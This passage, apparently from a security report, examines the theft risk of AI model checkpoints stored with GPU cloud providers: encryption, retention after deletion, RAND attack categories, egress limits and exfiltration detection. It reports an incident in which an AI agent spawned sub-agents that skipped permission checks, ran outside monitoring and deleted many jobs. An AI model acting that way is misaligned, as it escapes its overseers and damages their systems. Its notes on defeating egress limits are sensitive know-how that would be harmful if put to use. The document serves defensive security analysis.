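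Dedicated VAST supports encryption in transit, but the customer has to set it up. For NFS, the customer can use Kerberos or, where the system supports it, TLS. A lab that uses Kerberos for encryption needs the krb5p mode, which both detects changes to the data and encrypts it, because krb5i only detects changes.

Whether traffic to CoreWeave's object store is encrypted depends on the address used. Traffic to the main address can be encrypted using HTTPS with TLS 1.2 or later. The LOTA address uses plain HTTP, and by default CoreWeave doesn't encrypt traffic between a customer's programs and LOTA or between LOTA on different servers. Some of this traffic may never leave the server, but data read from another server's cache does. With SSE-C, the header containing the key is also sent to LOTA unencrypted.

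Amazon's Lustre service encrypts traffic automatically, but only from types of server that support it, according to AWS's *Encrypting data in transit*. Azure's Lustre service has the same limitation, and the customer has to turn encryption on. Microsoft's *Enable and validate virtual network encryption with Azure Managed Lustre* explains that Azure normally still allows unencrypted traffic afterwards, so a server that doesn't support encryption keeps working without it. If the customer turns encryption on for an existing file system, it takes effect only after maintenance and a restart. Microsoft suggests capturing some network traffic to check that the encryption is working.

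Encryption in transit ends at the storage server, which decrypts the data before encrypting it again for the disk. It protects against someone listening on the network, but does not limit what the storage server and its administrators can see.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies haven't named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has confirmed a new and valid discovery about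 algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

The consequences for stored checkpoints can only be inferred. The weaknesses are probably in public-key algorithms, a group that includes RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because the companies recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key algorithms but not AES. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has also told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the flaws break the affected standards or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Fears about RSA and elliptic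 curves in particular are speculation. The Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to the news site Bloomingbit.

If the weaknesses are limited to public-key algorithms, the encrypted checkpoints on disk are probably safe, because storage systems encrypt them with AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) does describe an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, but the attack doesn't affect systems in use.

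Wrapped keys could be at more risk, depending on the provider. The customer-managed keys in Amazon's and Google's Lustre services are symmetric, so a flaw in public-key algorithms shouldn't let anyone unwrap a data key. Azure wraps data keys with RSA. Someone who could break 2048-bit RSA could unwrap a data key without using Microsoft's key service, but would first have to steal both the wrapped key and the encrypted data. If the Financial Times report is correct, this is unlikely for now.

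Recorded network traffic is a bigger concern. A TLS connection usually sets up its temporary key with a public-key algorithm, so someone who records the connection today might be able to decrypt it once they can break that algorithm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*). A recording of an SSE-C upload over HTTPS would be especially useful because it contains both the checkpoint and its key. A recording of a VAST cluster fetching its data keys from an external key manager would contain only the keys, but these would decrypt any encrypted data stolen from the cluster. Client-side encryption with AES would protect the checkpoint in both cases, as long as the lab never sent its own keys over a vulnerable connection.

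An attacker might also be able to forge digital signatures, which use public-key algorithms too. On CoreWeave, a training job can get a temporary access key by presenting a token from the lab's login system, usually signed with RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm. With a forged token, an attacker could get a valid access key. The object store would then decrypt checkpoints for them, so they would not have to break any storage encryption unless the lab used SSE-C or client-side encryption.

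Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and to finish the critical ones earlier. Those plans don't cover the storage addresses, login services and key managers that their GPU clouds run. The NSA's advice includes moving to TLS 1.3, but CoreWeave's object store still accepts version 1.2, and Azure's network encryption uses a related protocol, DTLS 1.2. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, advises organisations to understand their cloud provider's plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography.

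## How long do copies survive after the lab deletes them?

A checkpoint that a lab deletes from CoreWeave's shared file system usually stays readable for about three days because automatic snapshots preserve it. A checkpoint deleted from CoreWeave's object store immediately can't be recovered by ordinary means, unless the lab has turned on versioning, which can preserve it indefinitely. With either system, remnants may stay on caches and replaced drives that the lab can't inspect. Destroying the encryption key would make those remnants unreadable too, but the provider can't do that for one customer on storage where all tenants share a key.

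### Files on the shared file system

CoreWeave takes a snapshot of each Distributed File Storage volume every six hours and keeps it for 72 hours. Suppose it takes them at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm, and a lab saves a checkpoint at 9 am on Monday and deletes it at 5 pm. The noon snapshot still contains the checkpoint and lasts until noon on Thursday, 67 hours after the deletion. If the lab had deleted the checkpoint just after 6 pm, a copy would have survived for almost 72 hours. No snapshot would have contained it if the lab had deleted it at 11 am.

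Users can read the old file without special tools, because each snapshot appears in a read-only folder called .snapshot that they can open from any directory on the volume. VAST Data's *Snapshots* explains that this folder is hidden and that a snapshot preserves the exact folder structure and contents. File permissions presumably carry over too, so an account that could read the checkpoint before it was deleted can probably still read it in the snapshot. Someone who steals that account's login after the deletion could therefore read it as well.

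Snapshots can greatly increase the number of copies if a lab deletes checkpoints quickly. Suppose a lab saves the trillion-weight model every hour and deletes each checkpoint once the next is complete. The directory holds one finished checkpoint, but the 12 snapshots from the past 72 hours each hold a different one, about 168 TB in total. If the lab instead keeps each checkpoint for a day, the directory holds 24 and the snapshots hold roughly 70 more.

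The lab may not notice these copies. VAST's software doesn't count snapshots towards a storage quota, and CoreWeave bills for the volume size the customer reserves, not the data in it. CoreWeave's description of the file system doesn't mention a way for customers to delete the automatic snapshots early.

For deleting many files at once, CoreWeave recommends moving them to a trash folder, .vast_trash. Once root moves a directory there, its contents disappear from view and the storage system deletes them in the background. CoreWeave warns that the files "can't be recovered", but this can only refer to recovery from the trash. Snapshots taken before the move should still contain them for up to 72 hours.

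Using the trash folder also weakens security. According to VAST Data's *Trash Folder (for Rapid Parallel File Deletion)*, a machine can use the folder only if the administrator exempts that machine from root squashing, the setting that limits what root on a GPU server can do to stored files. Neither company says when the background deletion will finish. VAST notes that after a large deletion, wiping the data from the physical drives may take a while.

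### Removing a whole volume

A separate grace period applies when a lab deletes an entire volume. CoreWeave marks the volume as released and keeps the data for 24 hours by default. During that time, according to CoreWeave's recovery instructions, someone with administrator rights on the cluster can attach the volume again under a new name and read everything on it. The program that removes expired volumes checks for them once an hour, according to CoreWeave's *Persistent Volume Management Operator*, so the data can remain recoverable for about 25 hours.

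After that, CoreWeave tells customers to ask its support team whether a VAST snapshot is still available, so some snapshots seem to outlast the volume and remain accessible at least to CoreWeave's staff. If the system keeps taking snapshots during the grace period, the last one could be taken just before the final removal and would expire about 97 hours after the lab deleted the volume. CoreWeave doesn't state whether snapshots continue during the grace period, so 97 hours is an upper estimate based on the documented defaults.

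| What the lab does | Longest time the checkpoint stays readable | How someone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file | 72 hours | .snapshot folder |
| Moves the file to the trash | 72 hours after the move, from earlier snapshots | .snapshot folder |
| Removes the volume | About 25 hours | New claim on the old volume |
| Removes the volume, and a snapshot survives it | Perhaps about 97 hours | Restoration by CoreWeave |

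A recovered volume can last much longer. CoreWeave advises customers to add a "protect" label to it, which stops the clean-up program from deleting it automatically. If the lab later deletes the volume again without removing the label, the checkpoints could stay there indefinitely. Snapshots set up by the lab could also stay indefinitely, since they follow the lab's schedule rather than CoreWeave's.

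On Dedicated VAST, the lab controls the snapshot schedule, so it can shorten the 72 hours or do without snapshots. But VAST Data warns that a new expiry time applies only to future snapshots. The software can replicate snapshots to another cluster or to an outside object store, and it never deletes the copies in the object store. An administrator can also turn a snapshot into a writable clone on the same cluster or a connected one. The clone is a new set of files, so deleting the original checkpoint doesn't affect it.

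### Deleted objects and old versions

CoreWeave leaves versioning off in new object storage buckets. When the lab deletes a checkpoint from one of these buckets, there is no grace period, and no snapshot folder or off-site backup to restore it from.

When versioning is on, an ordinary deletion only hides the checkpoint. The store adds a delete marker, and requests for the checkpoint by name return a "404 Not Found" error, but a request that includes the old version's ID still returns all the data. An account that can list versions can find that ID, as CoreWeave shows in its guide to versioned buckets. Overwriting the checkpoint doesn't erase it either, because the store keeps the earlier version. To erase it, the lab has to delete each version by its ID or set a lifecycle rule to do so.

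Lifecycle rules delete objects automatically at a given age, but a lab can easily misjudge when. CoreWeave counts the age from the upload and rounds up to the next midnight in UTC. A checkpoint uploaded at 2 pm on 1 June under a seven-day rule becomes eligible for deletion at the start of 9 June, and physical deletion can take longer. In a versioned bucket, that rule only adds a delete marker and keeps the data as an old version. The lab needs a second rule to delete old versions. If both rules are set to seven days, the data stays for a little over two weeks.

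A new lifecycle configuration replaces the entire old one, so an engineer who uploads a rule for log files and leaves out the existing rule for checkpoints turns off automatic deletion of checkpoints. On CoreWeave, the change also cancels deletions that were already pending.

Failed uploads can also leave copies behind. Software usually uploads large files in parts, and if a job crashes halfway, the store keeps the parts until a person or an automatic rule cancels the upload. These parts can contain a large share of the weights. On CoreWeave, a lab can check for them by trying to delete the bucket, which returns an error unless the lab has removed everything in it, including old versions, delete markers and unfinished uploads. A successful deletion is therefore good evidence that the lab left no objects in the bucket, but not that the data has been erased from the drives.

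CoreWeave's archive class can hold checkpoints outside the bucket's data centre, and reading one doesn't move it back to ordinary storage. The lab normally archives objects one at a time, by writing or copying them there, but a setting called Automated Archive can move them for a whole bucket. An engineer who turns it on to save money may send old checkpoints to a site that the lab's security team has never assessed. CoreWeave's overview doesn't explain how quickly the archive physically erases deleted data.

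### Caches, replaced drives and reused servers

Deleting a checkpoint from CoreWeave's object store may leave a copy in LOTA, the caching software on CoreWeave's servers. LOTA checks each request with the object store first, so an ordinary request for the deleted checkpoint should fail. But CoreWeave doesn't say whether deletion also clears the cached copy, which a server's administrators may be able to read. If the copy remains, it lasts until newer data replaces it or the server restarts.

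On a large cluster, new data could take a long time to displace a cached checkpoint. CoreWeave's LOTA cache discards data only when it needs space, starting with whatever the cluster's jobs have gone longest without reading. At the default of 1 TiB per server, 1,000 servers could hold about 78 checkpoints of 14 TB each. (Another version of CoreWeave's page gives the default as 3 TiB.) Customers can also load objects into the cache before any job reads them, a feature CoreWeave (2026) promotes for restoring checkpoints.

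According to CoreWeave's *Local storage*, the key that encrypts a server's local disks exists only in the server's memory, so restarting the server makes the data on those disks unrecoverable. Until then, files in the standard kind of temporary directory disappear when the job ends, but files the job wrote directly to a path on the server remain, and another job on that server can read them until someone deletes them. A training server that runs for weeks without restarting could accumulate many of these files.

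Memory-only keys also make failed local drives less dangerous. CoreWeave mirrors the data on its standard eight-drive servers, so each drive has a duplicate. When one fails, a technician can remove it, with its data still on it, while the server is running. Nobody can overwrite a drive that no longer works, but its data is unreadable without the key.

Drives from the shared file system and the object store are harder to judge. The keys for those systems have to survive restarts, so removing a drive doesn't destroy them. When an object-store drive fails, CoreWeave rebuilds its fragments on other hardware, but the old fragments remain on the failed drive. If the lab later deletes the checkpoint, that doesn't erase them. As with a stolen drive, the risk is small as long as the key stays safe. CoreWeave doesn't explain in its storage guides whether it shreds such drives, wipes them or returns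 them to the manufacturer.

The same memory-only key should protect the lab's data when its servers go to another tenant, since a server normally restarts first, which erases the key. Amazon instead wipes a machine's local flash drives when the customer powers it down, according to Dell's *SDS Devices Missing Data After Reboot in AWS or Azure Cloud Environment*. On bare metal, a lab that installs its own operating system may replace the software that encrypts the disks. It would then have to set up similar encryption itself or trust the provider to wipe the drives.

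### Overwriting, sanitising and destroying the key

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known guidance on erasing storage devices, Special Publication 800-88. The current version, Revision 2 of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. Its public draft defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a method that stops someone with ordinary recovery software may not stop an intelligence service with a laboratory.

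The guidance has three levels, which Cyber Compliance Watch summarises:

- Clear overwrites the storage that a user can normally reach.
- Purge uses stronger methods designed to withstand laboratory attacks, such as erasing every block of a flash drive or destroying the encryption key.
- Destroy makes the device unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

Overwriting is an unreliable way to erase a checkpoint on rented storage. A flash drive usually writes new data to fresh cells and marks the old ones for later erasure, so the old data can remain in cells that users can't reach. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, notes that Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-88 warns of such unintended disclosure when people rely on Clear, the category that includes ordinary overwriting, for modern drives. VAST's software also keeps a checkpoint's original blocks for as long as a snapshot refers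 to them, even if the lab fills the file with random numbers before deleting it.

The lab can't purge or shred the drives either, because they belong to the provider and usually hold other customers' data. It has to trust the provider's process, often without seeing it. Revision 2 gives this problem more attention than the 2014 edition did. According to NIST, the new version focuses on running an organisation-wide sanitisation programme and addresses how far to trust a vendor's implementation of the erasure methods.

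Cryptographic erase means destroying the encryption key instead of finding and deleting every copy of the data. Once the last copy of the key is gone, everything encrypted under it is unreadable, including snapshots, archived objects, old versions and fragments on drives that left the building months ago. This works only if the system encrypted the data before writing it and nobody has kept a spare key. It doesn't affect readable copies in memory or in a thief's possession.

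Cryptographic erase also depends on how much data the key covers. Suppose labs A and B share a VAST cluster with a single key, as the tenants of Distributed File Storage do. If lab A ended its contract and CoreWeave destroyed the key to erase its checkpoints, lab B would lose its checkpoints too. CoreWeave could first re-encrypt lab B's data under a new key, but that would mean rewriting many petabytes for a departing customer. In practice, CoreWeave can use cryptographic erase on such a cluster only when it retires the whole system, and until then lab A has to rely on ordinary deletion.

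If each lab had its own key, CoreWeave could destroy lab A's key without affecting lab B's data. This would make all of lab A's data unreadable at once, so it suits the end of a contract better than the daily deletion of old checkpoints. To erase checkpoints individually, the lab needs a separate key for each one. It can supply these keys to CoreWeave's object store (SSE-C) or, on any storage, encrypt the files itself. Deleting a 32-byte key would then make every encrypted copy of a 14 TB checkpoint unreadable, provided the lab also deletes the key from its own backups.

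### Deletion at other providers and at the end of a contract

Other large clouds have similar delays, but some give the customer more control over them. On Amazon's file service based on NetApp software, customers choose the snapshot policy and can delete snapshots. AWS's *Protecting your data with snapshots* describes a volume that seemed to contain only 140 KB of user data, although it had held 9.8 GB before someone deleted the files. The snapshots might still refer to the old data. DigitalOcean's *How to Create a Network File Storage Snapshot* explains how customers can list and delete their snapshots. On Filestore, one of Google's file services, deletion takes effect immediately but the system reclaims the space later in the background, according to Google Cloud's *Delete data from a file share*.

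How a provider handles a lab's data after the lab leaves depends on their contract. CoreWeave's two published contracts differ considerably, but both let the company keep data that the law requires it to keep.

| | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI (2025) | CoreWeave's contract with Meta (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| During the contract | "Zero retention policy" | Meta can delete data as far as the service allows |
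| After the contract | The zero-retention clause still applies | CoreWeave deletes all data, including copies, if Meta asks |
| Permitted delay | Set by unpublished security standards | A recovery period, with its length blacked out |
| Reuse of servers | If CoreWeave ends the contract, it must remove OpenAI's confidential information first | No specific clause, but a general duty to delete data securely |

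OpenAI's terms seem stricter, but without the security standards it isn't clear what "zero retention" means in practice. Read literally, it would rule out keeping deleted files in snapshots for 72 hours. But the contract covers bare-metal servers, so OpenAI might not use CoreWeave's shared file system. Meta's contract explicitly mentions existing copies, but Meta has to request deletion and then wait out the recovery period.

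CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* lets customers covered by the EU's Data Act end a contract at any time with two months' notice. A lab could use that time to move its checkpoints elsewhere, delete the originals and check that the snapshots have expired before it loses access.

### The conflict with recovery

The features that preserve deleted checkpoints also help labs recover lost data. CoreWeave advertises its automatic snapshots as protection against "massive data losses". If an engineer deletes the wrong directory, the lab can copy the files back from .snapshot. The lab could also recover from ransomware such as ENCFORGE, which could encrypt the files in a directory but not the read-only copies in its snapshots. It would have to notice within three days, before the last good snapshot expired.

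An attacker with a storage administrator's login could delete the snapshots first. VAST therefore offers "indestructible" snapshots, which even administrators can't delete or set to expire sooner. Computer Weekly's *Vast boosts QLC flash offer with ransomware-proof snapshots* describes them as a defence against accidents and attackers who have stolen system credentials. According to VAST Data, the policy that creates the snapshots has the same protection, so a rogue administrator can't switch it off and wait for the existing snapshots to expire.

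If an indestructible policy keeps daily snapshots for 30 days, a checkpoint saved to the wrong volume could survive for a month after the lab deletes it. VAST Data's *Indestructibility Overview* describes how to unlock the protection, but doing so requires specially enrolled staff and encrypted codes, some of which come from VAST's support team. The protection comes back automatically after an hour.

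Buckets in CoreWeave's object store are unversioned by default, so if an intruder deletes or overwrites the checkpoints, CoreWeave has no earlier version to restore. Turning on versioning helps, but lifecycle rules can delete objects even when an access policy forbids deletion. Someone with permission to change those rules could use them to delete every object and every old version in the bucket, including those stored before the change. The lab therefore has to guard that permission as carefully as the permission to delete.

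Snapshots are probably worth having for a lab that already keeps hundreds of checkpoints. Three days of snapshots add little to what a thief could take, while losing every checkpoint could mean losing the whole run. The case for snapshots is weaker if the lab keeps only a few copies or has just deleted a model it considers dangerous. Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key would ease the conflict between recovery and deletion, since the lab could keep copies that nobody can delete and still make any of them unreadable by destroying its key. But the lab would then need to protect the keys from accidents and ransomware.

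## Why do stored checkpoints add to the risk of theft beyond the live cluster?

Stored checkpoints add to the risk of theft because someone can copy a whole model from storage without breaking into the training job. They put the weights in more places, expose them to more people and software, and often outlast the training run. Labs routinely read whole checkpoints, so a theft can look like ordinary work. The added risk is small if the attacker already controls the training cluster and much larger if they can reach only the storage. Limits on outbound data can slow a theft enough for the lab to notice it, but a limit at the edge of the lab's cluster may not apply to data that leaves through the provider's storage network.

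### Checkpoints in RAND's attack categories

RAND (2024) used published cases and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

One of the 38 attack vectors RAND lists is finding "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND's examples include leftover training checkpoints that an organisation keeps by accident and then forgets, as well as backups and researchers' local copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't properly secured. The incidents RAND cites come from outside AI. Attackers got Uber's user data from database backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied personal data on 17.5 million people.

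RAND puts this method in the category "bypassing primary security system altogether". A lab is unlikely to forget the main directory of a current training run, so the category fits old and stray checkpoints best. But checkpoints in daily use give attackers more options in most of the other categories. The table uses RAND's categories, but its right-hand column is an inference.

| RAND's category | What stored checkpoints add |
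|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Storage servers run software with flaws of its own |
| Compromising existing credentials | An access key or administrator login for the storage may be enough to read the weights |
| Undermining the access control system | A faulty permission check could expose every checkpoint |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Leftover checkpoints and misconfigured buckets may have weaker protection |
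| AI-specific attacks | Little, since most of these target a running model or the software around it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Unencrypted checkpoints may cross the network at every save |
| Unauthorised physical access | More drives and servers hold the weights, perhaps at more sites |
| Supply chain attacks | The storage vendor's software and staff become a way in |
| Human intelligence | Thieves can bribe or pressure more people |

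### More places hold the weights

The risk of theft depends more on how many places hold checkpoints than on how many copies exist. A directory with 2,160 hourly checkpoints is one target, because anyone who can read one of them can probably read the rest. Copying a checkpoint to another company's bucket adds another target, with its own administrators, settings and login keys.

Suppose each place that stores the weights has a 2% chance per year, an invented figure, of a break-in that exposes them. With three places, the chance of at least one such break-in is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9% per year. The total would be lower if the same break-in tended to expose all three, and higher if the added places were less secure than the first. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026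 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog.

Stored checkpoints can let an intruder who controls only one server steal the whole model. If the software splits a trillion-weight model across 1,024 GPUs, each GPU holds about 2 GB of 16-bit weights, and a server with eight GPUs holds less than 1% of the model. An intruder on that server who can also open the checkpoint directory can read the whole model. An attacker with root on all the training cluster's servers gains little from the stored copies, because the cluster also holds unencrypted weights.

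### More people and systems can reach them

The provider's staff may already be able to access the weights on the GPU servers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. If so, a provider that wanted a lab's model could take it from the running machines, and stored checkpoints would add little to the risk of theft by the provider.

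A commenter replied that Amazon built its Nitro servers so that no employee can access customer data on them, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. They were discussing servers that run models, but better protection of those servers makes a cloud's storage more attractive to a dishonest employee, since storage systems normally decrypt files for any account with permission. Some of the people who maintain storage, such as the vendor's engineers, may have no access to the GPU servers.

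It is less clear how many of these people would want to steal a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and also host Anthropic's. Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. An Anthropic employee doubted that executives would approve a theft. Neoclouds mainly rent out chips, so they would have less use for the weights themselves, but one of their employees could still sell a copy.

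Some storage is harder to reach from outside. An outsider with a stolen login for CoreWeave's shared file system would still have to get into the lab's cluster first. This extra step doesn't protect against an intruder already on a GPU server or an administrator of the storage system.

When CoreWeave (2025) launched its object store, it promised that customers could reach a single dataset from any region, from other clouds and from their own buildings. A stolen access key may therefore also work from anywhere, unless the lab restricts which networks can use it.

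### Copies outlast the run

When a training run ends, the GPUs start another job and the weights disappear from their memory. The checkpoints stay in storage until someone deletes them, and the data sometimes remains even after that. If a lab keeps the checkpoints of a 90-day run for two more years, thieves have 820 days to steal them rather than 90.

Long storage adds less risk for the final version of a model that the lab releases, because its weights are already on the servers that handle customer requests, often for many months. Old checkpoints also lose value as the field advances, and a two-year-old one may be worse than models that anyone can download. Long storage therefore adds the most risk for recent models that the lab hasn't released and for versions it never meant to release, such as one without guardrails.

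### Whole-model reads are normal

RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to detect. This is plausible for a server that answers customers, because it normally sends out text and several terabytes of outgoing data would look strange. RAND also notes that most uses of a finished model don't require free access to all the weights, so a lab can put them behind an interface that makes copying difficult. But a training job that restarts from a checkpoint has to read the entire checkpoint.

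Reads of several terabytes are routine on checkpoint storage. Wan and colleagues counted 34,800 checkpoint loads at ByteDance in six months, or about 190 a day, for models of all sizes. One more load per day would increase the total by about half a percent, which nobody would notice on a graph of traffic.

The destination of a download is a better clue to theft than the volume of data. A lab knows which machines should be loading its checkpoints, so a download to an unfamiliar address should stand out even among normal reads. The lab has to log reads and check the logs quickly for this to work. It also doesn't help if the thief uses one of the lab's own machines and accounts.

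Copying from storage is also unlikely to disturb the training run. A program that slows one GPU server holds up the whole run, and engineers will probably investigate. Storage has much more spare capacity. A copy at 10 gigabits per second would run at less than 1/700 of the speed at which Everpure's record-setting system wrote checkpoints.

An incident at Anthropic shows that detection can depend on visible damage. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. There is no sign that any agent read model weights, but if one had copied a checkpoint without deleting anything, Anthropic might not have noticed.

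### What a partial or mid-training copy is worth

A thief who gets only some of a checkpoint's files may have nothing useful, because a model with missing layers normally doesn't work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND treats this as an open question.

Splitting a checkpoint into thousands of pieces protects it from someone who steals a single drive, but does little against someone who steals the training job's account, because that account can read every piece.

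A complete checkpoint from the middle of a run, by contrast, is a working model. No public study appears to have examined what such a checkpoint is worth to a thief. One rough measure is the computing that went into it. A thief who steals a checkpoint saved 90% of the way through pre-training avoids paying for 90% of the pre-training computation.

A model's predictions improve quickly early in training and more slowly later, so a checkpoint from halfway through may already be a decent model. But frontier labs compete over the last improvements. Developers also commonly reduce the optimizer's step size towards the end of a run, which often improves the model noticeably, so a checkpoint saved just before that phase can be worse than its position in the run suggests.

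A checkpoint's value also depends on who steals it. A criminal who wants a working assistant would prefer one from late in post-training. A rival lab or a government could do its own post-training, so a checkpoint from the end of pre-training would save it most of the work. Continuing the pre-training would require the optimizer state, suitable data, compatible software and a large cluster, and few thieves have all of these.

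Early checkpoints are therefore worth much less than late ones, but this reduces the overall risk only slightly, because a run can leave hundreds of late checkpoints and a thief needs only one.

### Unreleased models raise the stakes

Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale, but theft may be the only way for an outsider to get an unreleased one. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Every new model exists for a time only inside the lab and on the lab's rented machines. During training, the checkpoints may be the only complete copies in storage.

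A lab's safeguards may also be separate from the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's generally available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but comes with more classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic held the model back from general release until these were ready. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without the classifiers.

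People have already tried to access restricted models through a lab's suppliers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. But the tip suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had missed the contractors' access.

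Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow. According to ai.rud.is, theft becomes relatively more attractive as labs check their customers more strictly and make it harder to train rival models on their outputs.

### How long a copy takes

The time to copy a checkpoint depends on its size and the speed of the slowest part of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

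The table applies this to the trillion-weight model. It assumes a steady connection and ignores overhead.

| Speed | 16-bit weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) | All hourly checkpoints from 90 days (30 PB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes | 28 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours | 9 months |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13 days | 76 years |
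| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 130 days | 760 years |

At ordinary data-centre connection speeds, the size of the weights does little to hinder theft. Stealing the entire collection would take months, but copying a single late checkpoint takes less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes nearly two days, which gives the lab a realistic chance to notice and stop the theft.

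CoreWeave's storage network can run much faster than any speed in the table. CoreWeave advertises "400 GBps-capable ports". Read literally, that means 400 gigabytes per second, which would transfer 2 TB in five seconds. Network equipment is usually rated in gigabits, so the figure may mean 400 gigabits per second, which would take 40 seconds. An outsider would rarely get either speed, because the receiving system would have to accept data just as fast.

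CoreWeave also charges nothing for outbound data or for requests to its object store. On a cloud that does charge, an unexpected item on the bill could reveal a theft, but the bill would arrive late and a few extra terabytes would barely show in a frontier lab's traffic. Free transfer therefore makes a theft only slightly harder to detect.

### Limits on outbound data

A lab can deliberately slow large transfers by limiting egress, the data that leaves the environment holding the weights. An egress limit works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

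Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than the other controls. The company aims to lower the limit over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic said that introducing the limits had also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

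Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for the benefit of a slower transfer. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, and the transfer takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability:

(1 − p)^T

Suppose p, the daily chance of detection, is 5%. A thief copying the 2 TB of weights at 10 gigabits per second is almost certain to succeed. The chance of success falls to 91% at 100 megabits per second, 39% at 10 megabits, and below 0.01% at 1 megabit, when the transfer takes 185 days. A real lab's chance of detection will vary from day to day, but the example shows why a bandwidth limit has to be very low to work well.

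Compression weakens these limits. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could shrink a model's weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, although they mainly tested models with only 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 185 days to less than 12 and raise the thief's chance of success from almost nothing to 55%.

### What has happened to the limits since 2025

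Anthropic still used the egress limits in 2026. In its February risk report, it listed them first among ten notable security controls, but claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. The August report lists them again. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the limit itself. It also says its ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop governments with new attack methods or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

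In 2025, Anthropic described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on isolated networks, with no internet connection, if that became necessary. In May 2026, it doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon, but it didn't mention checkpoint storage.

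Much of the recent research is also about inference. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* shows how to send answers in far fewer bits, for example by having a model shorten the text before compressing it. A lab could then set a tighter limit without cutting off its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to check whether a server's responses came from the model, so a thief can hide less data in them. In a test on one model, this slowed a theft by a factor of at least 200.

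Checkpoint traffic is harder to limit because it consists of copies of the weights. At Meta's rate, the trillion-weight model produces 600 TB of checkpoints a day, an average of 56 gigabits per second. If this traffic had to cross the boundary where the lab applies its limit, the limit would have to be at least that high, and the 2 TB a thief needs would be only 0.3% of a normal day's traffic. The limit can work only if the checkpoint storage is inside the boundary with the GPUs and copies to other sites are rare enough for someone to approve each one.

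A thief may also be able to get around the limit by stealing a key to the stored weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that checking responses can slow the theft of a whole model but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, such as the electrical signals that equipment gives off. Many experts think these channels are too slow to leak full weights, but they can leak a key that gives access to the weights. The access key to a storage bucket is one such secret. If it works from outside the lab's network, the thief could download the checkpoint directly from the object store.

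### Does a lab's limit cover the provider's storage?

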